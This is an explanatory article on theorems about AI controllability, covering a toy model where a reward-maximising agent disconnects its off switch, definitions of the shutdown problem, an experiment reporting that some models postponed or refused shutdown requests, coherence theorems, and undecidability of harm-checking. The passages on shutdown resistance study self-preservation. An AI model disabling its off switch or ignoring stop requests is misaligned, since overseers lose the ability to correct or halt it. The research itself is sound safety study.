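# Theorems about AI controllability: what has been proved and which claims remain untestable

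## What a theorem about AI control consists of

AI control is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Whether people will keep that ability as AI systems become more capable is a central question of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing serious harm. The question has become practical because many AI systems now work as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can perform complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight.

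People have made sweeping claims about AI control for decades, and some researchers have tried to replace them with theorems. This work, called formalisation, involves defining the terms, stating the assumptions and reaching a conclusion that a proof can establish or a counterexample can refute. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's remark that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" and the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge's view that confining an advanced AI is "intrinsically impractical". Other people are just as sure that someone can always switch an AI off.

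### Containment, control and alignment

Containment means preventing an AI from acting on the outside world in harmful ways, whatever its goals are. Babcock and his co-authors think of it as a set of barriers around the system that is useful during testing but is not a long-term solution to the safety problem. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, defines it more mathematically: system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about the states that A desires. Alignment is an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

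An AI can be contained, controlled or aligned without being all three. A program on a sealed machine with no network connection is contained even if it ignores every instruction. An agent with full access to the web that halts whenever its operator tells it to is controlled but not contained. An AI could in principle be aligned even if nobody could stop it. Researchers use a fourth word, corrigibility, for an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers. Like alignment, corrigibility is a property of the agent, but its purpose is to preserve control.

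### An agent with three states

Most of the theorems concern an idealised agent in a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent acts step by step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the components of the process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

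A toy example with three states shows how such a model works. An agent does a useful job and has an off switch. In the state Running, people can still press the switch. In Bypassed, the agent has disconnected it. The third state is Off.

| State | Action | Reward this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | work | 1 | Running with probability 3/4; Off with probability 1/4, because people press the switch |
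| Running | disconnect the switch | 0 | Bypassed |
| Bypassed | work | 1 | Bypassed |
| Off | none | 0 | Off |

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The agent has a choice only in Running, so there are two fixed policies to compare, "always work" and "disconnect". The objective is the quantity the agent maximises, which here is the total reward with later rewards discounted. The discount factor in this example is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent compares expected values, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

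In Bypassed the agent earns 1 at every step forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Disconnecting the switch takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing, and leads to Bypassed, so from Running it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let W be the value of always working. The agent earns 1 now, and with probability 3/4 it is in the same position one step later, so W = 1 + 0.9 × 3/4 × W. That gives W ≈ 3.08, which is less than 9, so the best policy is to disconnect the switch.

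The agent disconnects the switch because it earns nothing in Off, even though the reward function has no term for survival. Almost any other task would have created the same incentive. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources.

The toy also has a misspecified objective, one that differs from what the designers actually want. They presumably want the work done *and* want the switch to keep working, and the reward counts only the work. If they forced the agent to leave the switch alone, its expected value would fall from 9 to about 3.08. The usual name for performance given up in exchange for a safety property is the safety tax. (By the designers' own lights the loss may be no loss at all, since they presumably had reasons for pressing the switch.)

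### From a sentence to a theorem

Some people confidently assert that a powerful AI will resist being switched off, and others deny it just as confidently. Turning this claim into a theorem takes several steps.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the button with a request. It lets agents cause a request, since an agent that invites shutdown just before it would do great damage is behaving well. It also applies the requirement only in specified circumstances, which for Thorstad's purposes are those where the agent's actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. An agent that ignores a stop request to finish a spreadsheet therefore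 fails Thornley's version but not Thorstad's.

"Resist" is just as hard to define. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down, even if it first delays or improperly influences the decision. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt set a stricter standard in *Human Control* (2023). They separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and count the system as shut down only when any subagents have stopped too, so an agent that switched itself off after starting a copy elsewhere would not meet the standard.

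In the toy example, "resist" means choosing to disconnect the switch. "Powerful" also needs a precise definition, and here it means that the agent can disconnect the switch and always finds the best policy.

The next step is to choose a model. We can use the table above, with variables in place of two of the numbers. Let p be the probability that people press the switch in a given step, and γ the discount factor, both between 0 and 1.

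Then come the assumptions. Some are easy to miss, because they are built into the table:

- The agent maximises expected discounted reward, and it knows the table.
- The reward in Off is zero.
- Disconnecting always works, costs one step, and brings no later punishment.
- People press the switch at random, so a press carries no information about whether the work is going badly.

The conclusion now has a short proof. Always working is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and disconnecting is worth γ/(1 − γ). Disconnecting is worth more exactly when (1 − γ)² < pγ², and taking square roots turns this into γ > 1/(1 + √p). The theorem is therefore that *if the assumptions hold, the agent disconnects its switch whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + √p)*. For p = 1/4 the threshold is 2/3, so the agent with γ = 0.9 disconnects its switch. For p = 1/100 the threshold is about 0.91, and the same agent leaves the switch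 alone, because shutdown is so rare that preventing it is not worth giving up a step of work.

Every theorem about AI control has this conditional form, and its proof establishes that the conclusion follows from what comes after the "if". Anyone who accepts the algebra must accept the conditional. But the original sentence was about real machines, and supporting it also requires an argument that a particular real system resembles the agent in the model closely enough for the conclusion to carry over. This modelling assumption is never part of the proof. Checking each line of the algebra above does not show whether a deployed language model maximises a discounted sum, or what its γ would be if it did. Support for the assumption has to come from measurements, experiments, or knowledge of how developers trained the system.

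Disputes about published theorems tend to concern this last step. Thorstad examines two prominent results on shutdown resistance, one by Thornley and one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, and does not claim to find a mistake in either derivation. The objection to Thornley's result is roughly to the last assumption in the list above. People usually have a reason for asking a machine to stop, so the request is evidence that carrying on would be bad, and an agent that gives weight to such evidence may well comply. The objection to Krakovna and Kramar's result is that trained systems do not meet its premise about which goals training is likely to produce. If both objections are right, the theorems are still true, but we can learn less from them about actual AI.

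The value of a conditional result therefore depends on its condition. In the discussion under the forum essay *Why theorems? A brief defence*, its author argues that statements of the form "if X, then this system is safe" help most when people have much more confidence in X than they already had in the system's safety. The toy theorem does badly on that test, because anyone who doubts that real AI systems will resist shutdown can just as easily doubt that they are reward maximisers that know the table.

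### What can become of a claim

A claim about controlling AI can be proved within a model, as the claim about disconnecting was for γ above the threshold, or refuted within one by a single counterexample. "An agent that maximises reward always disconnects its switch" is false in the toy model, since with γ = 0.5 and p = 1/4, working is worth 1.6 and disconnecting is worth 1. "An AI will not resist shutdown unless someone gives it a survival goal" is also false there, because the agent with γ = 0.9 has no such goal and still disconnects the switch. The second refutation is perhaps more useful, as it shows that the claim does not follow from the idea of a machine with a job to do, although people often defend it as though it did.

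Other claims are about what existing systems do, and these need an experiment. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents partway through programming and command-line tasks, and recorded what each of seven models did next. The models could check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models postponed the shutdown, refused it or carried on with the task in 0.8% of responses on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with human developers. The highest overall rate for a single model on any set was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set, though its rate was higher for some kinds of request and at some points in the task. When that model had no way to verify the request, its rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%.

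These numbers support the claim that some current agents sometimes continue after an instruction to stop. They count against the claim that capable agents generally do so, at least in ordinary coding work. It is less clear whether the agents were resisting, because a good part of the non-compliance looks like caution about forged messages. On the tasks with the highest overall rate, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Some agents verified the request and still carried on, which is harder to excuse. Results of this kind could not refute the inequality in the toy model, only show that these seven models are not the agents it is about.

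Some claims, such as "Humanity will lose control of AI", are not yet precise enough to prove or test. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often do not say what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and the potential for this has existed for a long time. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A person could therefore accept the claim under one definition and reject it under the other while believing the same facts. Chin and colleagues' definition is also not ready for a proof, since they deliberately leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to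 be settled case by case. Vague claims can sometimes be made precise, but some cannot be proved or tested by experiment even then.

The same English sentence can be provable, refutable or testable, depending on how it is made precise. In the toy model, "A powerful AI will resist being switched off" can be proved for patient agents and refuted as a claim about all agents. It can also be partly tested on current models. Reports that someone has "proved" or "disproved" it usually concern only one of its formal versions.

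### Impossibility theorems, predictions and guarantees

The theorems also differ in what they generalise over, and this affects how anyone can escape their conclusions.

An impossibility theorem rules out every method of a certain kind. The best-known example in this area is that no single algorithm can tell correctly, in finite time and for every possible program, whether running that program will cause harm. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The theorem implies nothing about any particular program, which may be easy to check. It also does not rule out less ambitious checkers, such as those that handle only a restricted class of programs or are allowed to answer "don't know".

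A theorem that predicts behaviour states what all or most agents that meet certain conditions will do. The off-switch inequality is one example. An engineer who wants different behaviour can try to build an agent that violates one of the conditions.

A design guarantee, by contrast, starts from a particular design and shows that the agent will have some desirable property in every environment of a given class. Suppose the toy agent also receives a reward of 1 per step in Off. Always working is now worth 1/(1 − γ), which is more than the γ/(1 − γ) from disconnecting, so the agent leaves its switch connected for every γ and every p. This guarantee covers only the actions in the table. If the reward in Off is 2 per step, and the agent can also press its own switch instead of working for a step, then with γ = 0.9 and p = 1/4 pressing is worth 18 and working is worth about 16.9, so the agent immediately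 switches itself off. Thornley's condition that an agent should not try to *cause* the pressing of the button is meant to exclude this behavior.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Its guarantees apply to actual software, so it requires fewer modelling assumptions than a theorem about an idealised agent. It still depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes and on the specification capturing what people meant by "safe".

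## Why researchers ask for theorems, and why others doubt their value

Some researchers want theorems about AI control, even though a conditional theorem takes effort to prove and leaves open whether its conditions hold for any real machine. They argue that stating a claim formally exposes its premises to criticism, and that a theorem might cover AI systems more capable than any yet tested. Sceptics reply that the proof does not address the hard part of the problem, and that researchers would learn more by spending their time on real systems.

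### Something definite to disagree with

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen read a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans. Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked for a model of the argument, since evolutionary biology and economics already have many models. He wanted it to assume that people will keep and copy the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that people can offer AIs incentives, much as an employer does with workers whose effort is hard to observe.

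Cowen made the demand more bluntly on the podcast EconTalk, in remarks transcribed in the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. He compared AI risk with COVID and climate change, where people can inspect the models, decide whether they like them, and test them against data. For AI, he said, there was not "a single model done" after 20 years of serious discussion.

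*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. A machine that distorts production in favour of machines can displace machines that only do their assigned work, as a mutation spreads through a population. Unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, such machines destabilise every efficient allocation, and in the only stable competitive equilibrium, consumption falls to catastrophic levels.

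Cowen welcomed an early draft in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2023) but questioned its assumptions. The model has constant returns to scale, so doubling all the inputs doubles the output, but if costs rose with scale, it would be harder for the machines to keep reproducing. As Cowen read the draft, the only human strategy is to destroy a mutant machine on detecting it, although better contracts should be available. The mutants might also grow at the expense of other machines instead of people. Whether or not these objections succeed, they are much more useful than the exchange in April, because each identifies an assumption that somebody can change to see whether the catastrophe still follows.

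On the other side of the debate, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say they would like to answer the critics who think their work will destroy the world, but "there is no standard argument to respond to".

One commenter on Cowen's challenge thought modelling was what the field needed least, because nobody knows which technical paths lead to human-level AI or what such a system would want. Another had already built a small simulation, in which alignment rises at first and then collapses once the AIs' ability to deceive exceeds humans' ability to oversee them. The second commenter said Cowen called it cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, and it applies to theorems too, because writing a premise down makes it easier to criticize but no more likely to be true.

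### Systems that nobody has tested

Another argument for theorems is that they can cover systems and situations nobody has tested. A test provides evidence about the system tested, in the situations the testers thought of, while a theorem applies to everything that meets its conditions. That could include larger models, unfamiliar surroundings and successors that an AI builds for itself. The forum essay in defence of theorems mentioned earlier calls for safety arguments that extend this far.

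In a 2015 statement of its approach, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that testing is essential but not sufficient for systems smarter than people. Its example was a 2002 experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One solution did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the designs on a simulated board with every feature the researchers considered relevant would have missed this solution, because they would probably not have thought to simulate radio reception.

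Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, raises a related worry called the "formalisation problem": much alignment work consists of observations about particular models, which makes it hard to generalise the results or compare techniques. Perrier proposes using control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to keep systems stable under disturbance. In one toy version, a model has weights w, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes the weights to w − u + noise, where u is a chosen update and the noise is random. A safety score y, such as the toxicity of the model's output, is c·w + noise, where c is a known vector. Standard methods can calculate the updates that keep y near its target.

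The problem is c, the fixed list of numbers that would turn a large language model's weights into a toxicity score by multiplication and addition. Nobody has such a list, and Perrier presents the equation only as the simplest stand-in. Still, a reader can see exactly which line to distrust, which is harder with prose about "steering models towards safety".

Reach matters most if people get only one chance. If AI capabilities improve slowly, developers can watch each generation fail in small ways and fix the next one, and the forum essay grants that data would then often be a better guide than theory. If capabilities jump, there may be no smaller failures to learn from. The essay's author expects slow progress, but argues that technical work does the most good in the fast scenarios because most of the danger lies there. A commenter argued instead that anyone who fears having only one chance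 should work on getting more. The two positions are largely compatible, because whether developers get several attempts depends partly on policy, and some people can work on that while others prepare for the case where it fails.

### MIRI's unlimited computer

To decide what to prove, MIRI looked for problems that nobody could yet solve even in a much easier version of the task. Its favourite simplification was to assume unlimited computing power. *Unbounded analysis*, a reference page on the method, defines it as working out the behaviour of a program that would need more computing power to run than is physically possible.

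The model for this approach is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that plays perfectly by searching every legal continuation. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. It is also far too large to carry out, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion more than 40 years later, did not attempt it. But Shannon's program showed that a machine could play chess in principle, and it gave programmers a definition of perfect play to approximate.

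MIRI then asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. There is a known brute-force method for a different task, getting a high score from a sealed box. The computer treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It discards those that conflict with its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. The method does not require examining what happens inside a hypothesis.

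No built-in score measures the amount of diamond, so the computer has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the right bonds. It must also keep the same goal when it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015 MIRI did not know how to write such a program for any computer. Adding a score does not solve the problem, because if the computer can open the box, the best-scoring plan is probably to open it and set the score to the maximum.

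Critics in the comments doubted that this would help with real AI. One suggested that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder. MIRI had also assumed that any highly reliable system would need some parts designed from scratch for safety and transparency, but developers train today's leading models and only partly understand their internals. The objection is fair against the algorithms, although MIRI never meant anyone to run them, but it is weaker against the questions, because a system that maximises a score has an incentive to tamper with the score even on a small computer, if it is capable enough to find a way.

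### Who owes a proof?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, places the burden of proof on those who believe that people can control highly capable AI. Control research assumes that they can, but Yampolskiy knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that such control is possible in principle. Computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, and he sees no reason to treat this problem differently.

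This is a fair complaint about overconfidence. But Yampolskiy's paper goes on to argue that control is impossible, and the lack of a proof that it is possible doesn't prove that. The paper also quotes a good reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He argues that the claim that nobody can build a friendly AI covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky separates two meanings of "impossible": a proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." In informal discussion, people easily treat the second as if it were the first.

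It is also odd to demand a proof before doing the research. The most direct way to prove that people can control a superintelligence is to describe a design and prove that it works, which is most of the research that Yampolskiy wants the proof to justify. Neither side can prove anything until someone states the problem formally. Yampolskiy collects dozens of published definitions and settles on asking how people can stay "safely in control" while they benefit from a "superior form of intelligence". The question is sensible, but "safely", "control" and "superior" would all need definitions before anyone could answer it with a theorem. He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable. There is a lot of room for theorems about systems between these two.

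### Doubts about the proofs themselves

A commenter on the forum essay argued that formulating the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. This objection is stronger now that AI systems can produce proofs. The commenter also doubted that a proof is always necessary. If a machine were safe exactly when the Goldbach conjecture is true (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), the commenter would happily switch it on without a proof, because the other evidence for the conjecture is so good.

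A different commenter imagined a team with a machine-checked proof that its training process produces a corrigible AI. The team runs the process, and the AI kills everyone. The proof had treated training as a smooth flow described by differential equations, but real training moves in steps of finite size. Midway through, training reached a saddle point, where the loss has zero slope but rises in some directions and falls in others. The real model left the saddle point on the opposite side from the one the smooth flow would have taken.

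An example with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Suppose training reduces the error (w² − 1)²/4, which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, with a hump between them at 0. Suppose also that the AI is safe at 1 and unsafe at −1, and that training starts at w = 2. A smooth flow runs downhill to 1 and stops there, so the team can prove that training ends safely. But real training moves in steps, each of which subtracts the step size times the slope. The slope is w³ − w, which is 6 at the start, so with a step size of 0.5 the first step goes from 2 to 2 − 3 = −1. The model has jumped over the hump to the unsafe point, and it stays there because the slope is zero. The proof is correct for the smooth flow but doesn't apply to training with steps of this size.

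The essay's author replied that this is just a badly chosen theorem. That is true of the one-weight example, and the repair is easy. Training from w = 2 ends at 1 for any step size below 1/3, and an engineer can check the step size. But the commenter also had in mind rounding errors, flipped bits, and a contractor who forgets part of the training schedule and adds it back too late. A theorem can allow for such failures only by assuming less, and then it usually proves less. The author accepts that limitation, and hopes to start with modest results, test them, and build stronger ones from them. A theorem with slightly false premises can still be informative. The commenter who raised the Goldbach example noted that a proof of corrigibility in a world of Newtonian physics could be good evidence about the same software in the real, quantum one.

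In the comments on *A brief case for theorems*, the Effective Altruism Forum posting of the same essay, one reader observed that gambling came millennia before probability theory, and central banking centuries before macroeconomics. Another could not think of a field of security, from crash tests to nuclear launch codes, where theorem-proving helps much. Others replied that it helps in cryptography and, they had heard, in planes and trains. A third reader said that proofs about deep learning, the kind of training behind today's AI, had mostly failed. MIRI lists precedents in which theory came first, such as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church working out a theory of computation before there were general-purpose computers to apply it to.

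Both sides cite the history of probability, which suggests that historical argument can settle little. People gambled for a very long time without a theory, but they also reasoned themselves into paradoxes for centuries until Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject firm foundations. Whether AI control can wait for its theory depends on how much harm mistakes would do in the meantime, so this is the same disagreement as the one about second chances.

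### The coherence theorems

People can credit theorems with a conclusion that none of them has, as a dispute about expected utility shows. For years, many people in AI safety thought they had a mathematical reason to expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility, as the agent with the off switch did.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* illustrates the reason with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If it holds an apple, it will pay a cent to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. It ends up with the same apple and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, since keeping the apple would have been better in one respect it cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions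 imply consistent utilities* presents such cases as glimpses of a large family of "coherence theorems". The inference was that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to some loss like this, and that capable agents will avoid such losses and therefore be maximisers.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023, posted as EJT), Elliott Thornley, whose definition of the shutdown problem appeared earlier, reviewed the theorems that people had cited. None of them has the required conclusion.

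| Theorem | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between gambles | They fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy a similar set of axioms | They fit expected utility maximisation |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets on its degrees of belief | It is safe from guaranteed losses only if its beliefs obey the laws of probability |
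| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | They behave like probabilities |
| Complete class | Preferences that are already complete and transitive | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities |

The first two rows do not concern dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness.

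Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. EJT argues that an agent can violate this even though it always has to choose something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. The second case is called a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps does not maximise expected utility.

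Someone might be able to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has a gap between B and each of them. It can take A, or turn A down and then choose between A− and B. Its preferences don't rule out turning A down and then choosing A−, so it might end up with A− when it could have had A. EJT proposes a rule that prevents this, under which the agent never chooses anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has turned down A, it then takes B.

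The rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which choices are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose instead that the agent has turned down A, the rule forbids B because B is worse than A, and the agent is left with C, which it likes even less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything on offer after A was therefore worse than A, and an agent that saw this coming would have taken A.

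In reply, the commenter habryka called the title plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. Habryka added that hardly anyone had claimed they prove that real AI systems will be perfect maximisers. He also challenged EJT to describe a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences that did not look foolish. Another commenter suggested some candidates: a system for which complete preferences would take too much computation, one that copies humans' incomplete preferences, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations.

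Others argued that decision theory is only about behaviour, and that an agent following EJT's rule will behave as if its preferences were complete. EJT conceded that this might happen after enough varied choices, though perhaps only after a very long time, and pointed out that behaviour alone predicts little. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but getting what it wants if it cares about the sequence of swaps. EJT did change the rule in response to the objection that an agent that turns down X for a gamble that goes badly should be free to accept something slightly worse than X. The revised rule applies only when no uncertainty has been resolved between the two choices.

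EJT seems to be right on the narrow question, since nobody in the discussion produced a theorem with the claimed conclusion. Habryka's complaint about the title is also reasonable, but the argument still needs a theorem about all agents that are not maximisers.

A few months later, *Let's look for coherence theorems* stated the claim as a precise conjecture about games of many turns and refuted it. The conjecture was that every strategy that does not maximise expected utility is dominated by another strategy. The counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number, in which a player can refuse to play or name a number. Naming the hidden number loses, and naming any other number wins. Refusing is better than losing but worse than winning.

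No strategy dominates refusal, because any number the player names could be the hidden one. But an expected utility maximiser would never refuse. Let a be the utility lost by going from refusal to a loss, and b the utility gained by going from refusal to a win. If the player believes that k is the hidden number with probability p, the expected utility of naming k exceeds that of refusing by b − p(a + b). Because there are infinitely many numbers to name, some have a p small enough to make this difference positive, however large a is.

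One reader objected that refusing such a good bet means giving up free money. The post's author replied that calling the bet good assumes the player has odds in mind, which is part of what a coherence theorem is supposed to prove. The conjecture does hold for single-turn games, by the complete class theorem. The author left open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

Researchers therefore need to measure whether a trained model behaves like an expected utility maximiser. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger language models mostly satisfy the expected utility axioms, though sometimes with unappealing goals. This is some evidence that theorems about maximisers apply to real systems, and better evidence than the coherence theorems provided. It does not show whether a model is safe, because a model can satisfy every axiom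 while pursuing an objective that nobody wanted.

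## Why no program can check every AI for harm

The best-known impossibility theorem about AI assumes only that the AI is a computer program, and it limits what a second program can find out by examining the AI. Unlike the coherence theorems, which were supposed to show what a capable agent's preferences must be like, it applies whatever the AI wants, and even if it wants nothing.

### The halting problem

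A program that counts down from ten finishes, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. Other programs are much harder to classify. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can correctly classify every program as finishing or running forever, and Alonzo Church independently reached the same conclusion.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is a checker called Halt that takes the text of any program and an input, and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether the program will finish on that input. Since a program's text is also data, a program can receive its own text as input. We can now write a program G that takes a text n and runs Halt on program n with input n. G then loops forever if Halt reports that program n finishes, and stops if Halt reports that it runs forever.

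When G runs on its own text, it loops if Halt reports that it will finish, and finishes if Halt reports that it will loop. Halt is wrong either way, so no checker of the kind we assumed can exist.

Anyone can still confirm that a program finishes by running it until it does. But a program still running after a year may be about to stop or may run forever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle, because waiting can show that it boils but not that it never will.

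### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to AI. It describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. In favor of containment, it assumes that somebody has already specified perfectly reliable control strategies in a programming language, so the argument does not depend on "harm" being vague. The argument uses three functions.

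| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Harm(R, D) | Returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise |
| Control(R, D) | Calls Harm(R, D), then blocks R if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE |
| HaltHarm(T, I) | Runs program T on input I, then runs HarmHumans(), an operation that harms humans and takes a finite time |

The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that Harm returns the correct answer in finite time for every R and D.
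2. Take any program T and input I, and consider HaltHarm(T, I). Running T is harmless in itself, because T is an abstract computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it reaches its second instruction, which happens exactly when T finishes on I.
3. Apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). The result is TRUE exactly when T finishes on I.
4. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm does not exist, and the "harming problem" is undecidable.

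Control cannot exist either, since anyone could solve the harming problem by seeing which programs it blocks.

The proof works without anyone running HaltHarm, and it applies to behaviors other than harm. If we replace HarmHumans() with an instruction to print the letter A, the same four steps show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will print an A. The proof assumes only that the checker is a program. A superintelligent AI used to check other AIs is also a program, so it cannot solve the problem for every case either.

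The theorem is about arbitrary programs, most of which are not superintelligent. To apply it to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program from its text. They argue that R must be able to do this because R and the world are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that D includes every input such a machine can run, and that R's programming language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

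The assumption that a machine can run any program does not by itself make it impossible to prove the machine harmless, because that depends on how its calculations affect the world. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, is also universal, given enough memory. Suppose it passes on every action of the programs it runs, including HarmHumans(). Predicting what it will do on every input is then as hard as the halting problem, even though the interpreter is one fixed program. If we rewrite it to do the programs' calculations but block all their actions, it can still simulate any program, and it is plainly harmless.

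### One program at a time

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but it leaves open the possibility of showing that a particular AI is harmless. Undecidability doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question about one program with one input, because either a checker that always prints TRUE or one that always prints FALSE will be correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and that takes a proof about the particular program.

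Proving that a particular program is harmless may be easy or extremely hard. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does harm, by opening a safe, only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no such number, so the program passes every test that anyone can run in practice. Proving that it is harmless would require proving the conjecture.

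Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before stopping among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can recognise all busy beavers. When their paper was written, nobody knew the busy beaver even for five states, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but had not been proved to. They took this as a sign of how hard it would be to inspect a superintelligence. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, confirming that a machine found in 1989 was the busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved this part of it by working through the difficult machines.

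Some authors draw much stronger conclusions from these theorems. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues to show that total containment "remains fundamentally out of reach", and recommends managing the risk instead. The theorem gives no reason to stop trying to contain a particular machine, though managing the risk may be good advice. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably. (Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable.) But a question can be undecidable for a class of programs and still be easy to answer for many programs in that class. Even a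 computer that can run any program behaves predictably if it is only used to add up invoices.

Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs to see how often a checker would meet a difficult case, and found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs built to cause it. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for an AI that writes programs designed to get past a checker.

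### Blocking whatever the checker cannot clear

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment unusually strictly. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act when there is not*. Sealing the machine in a computer that never produces any output does not meet this definition, because that would also stop harmless programs.

Their theorem therefore rules out a checker that always reaches a verdict, never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. Without the last requirement, a checker could simply block everything. A more useful checker passes the programs that it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But this checker's only errors are blocking harmless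 programs, and it never passes a harmful one.

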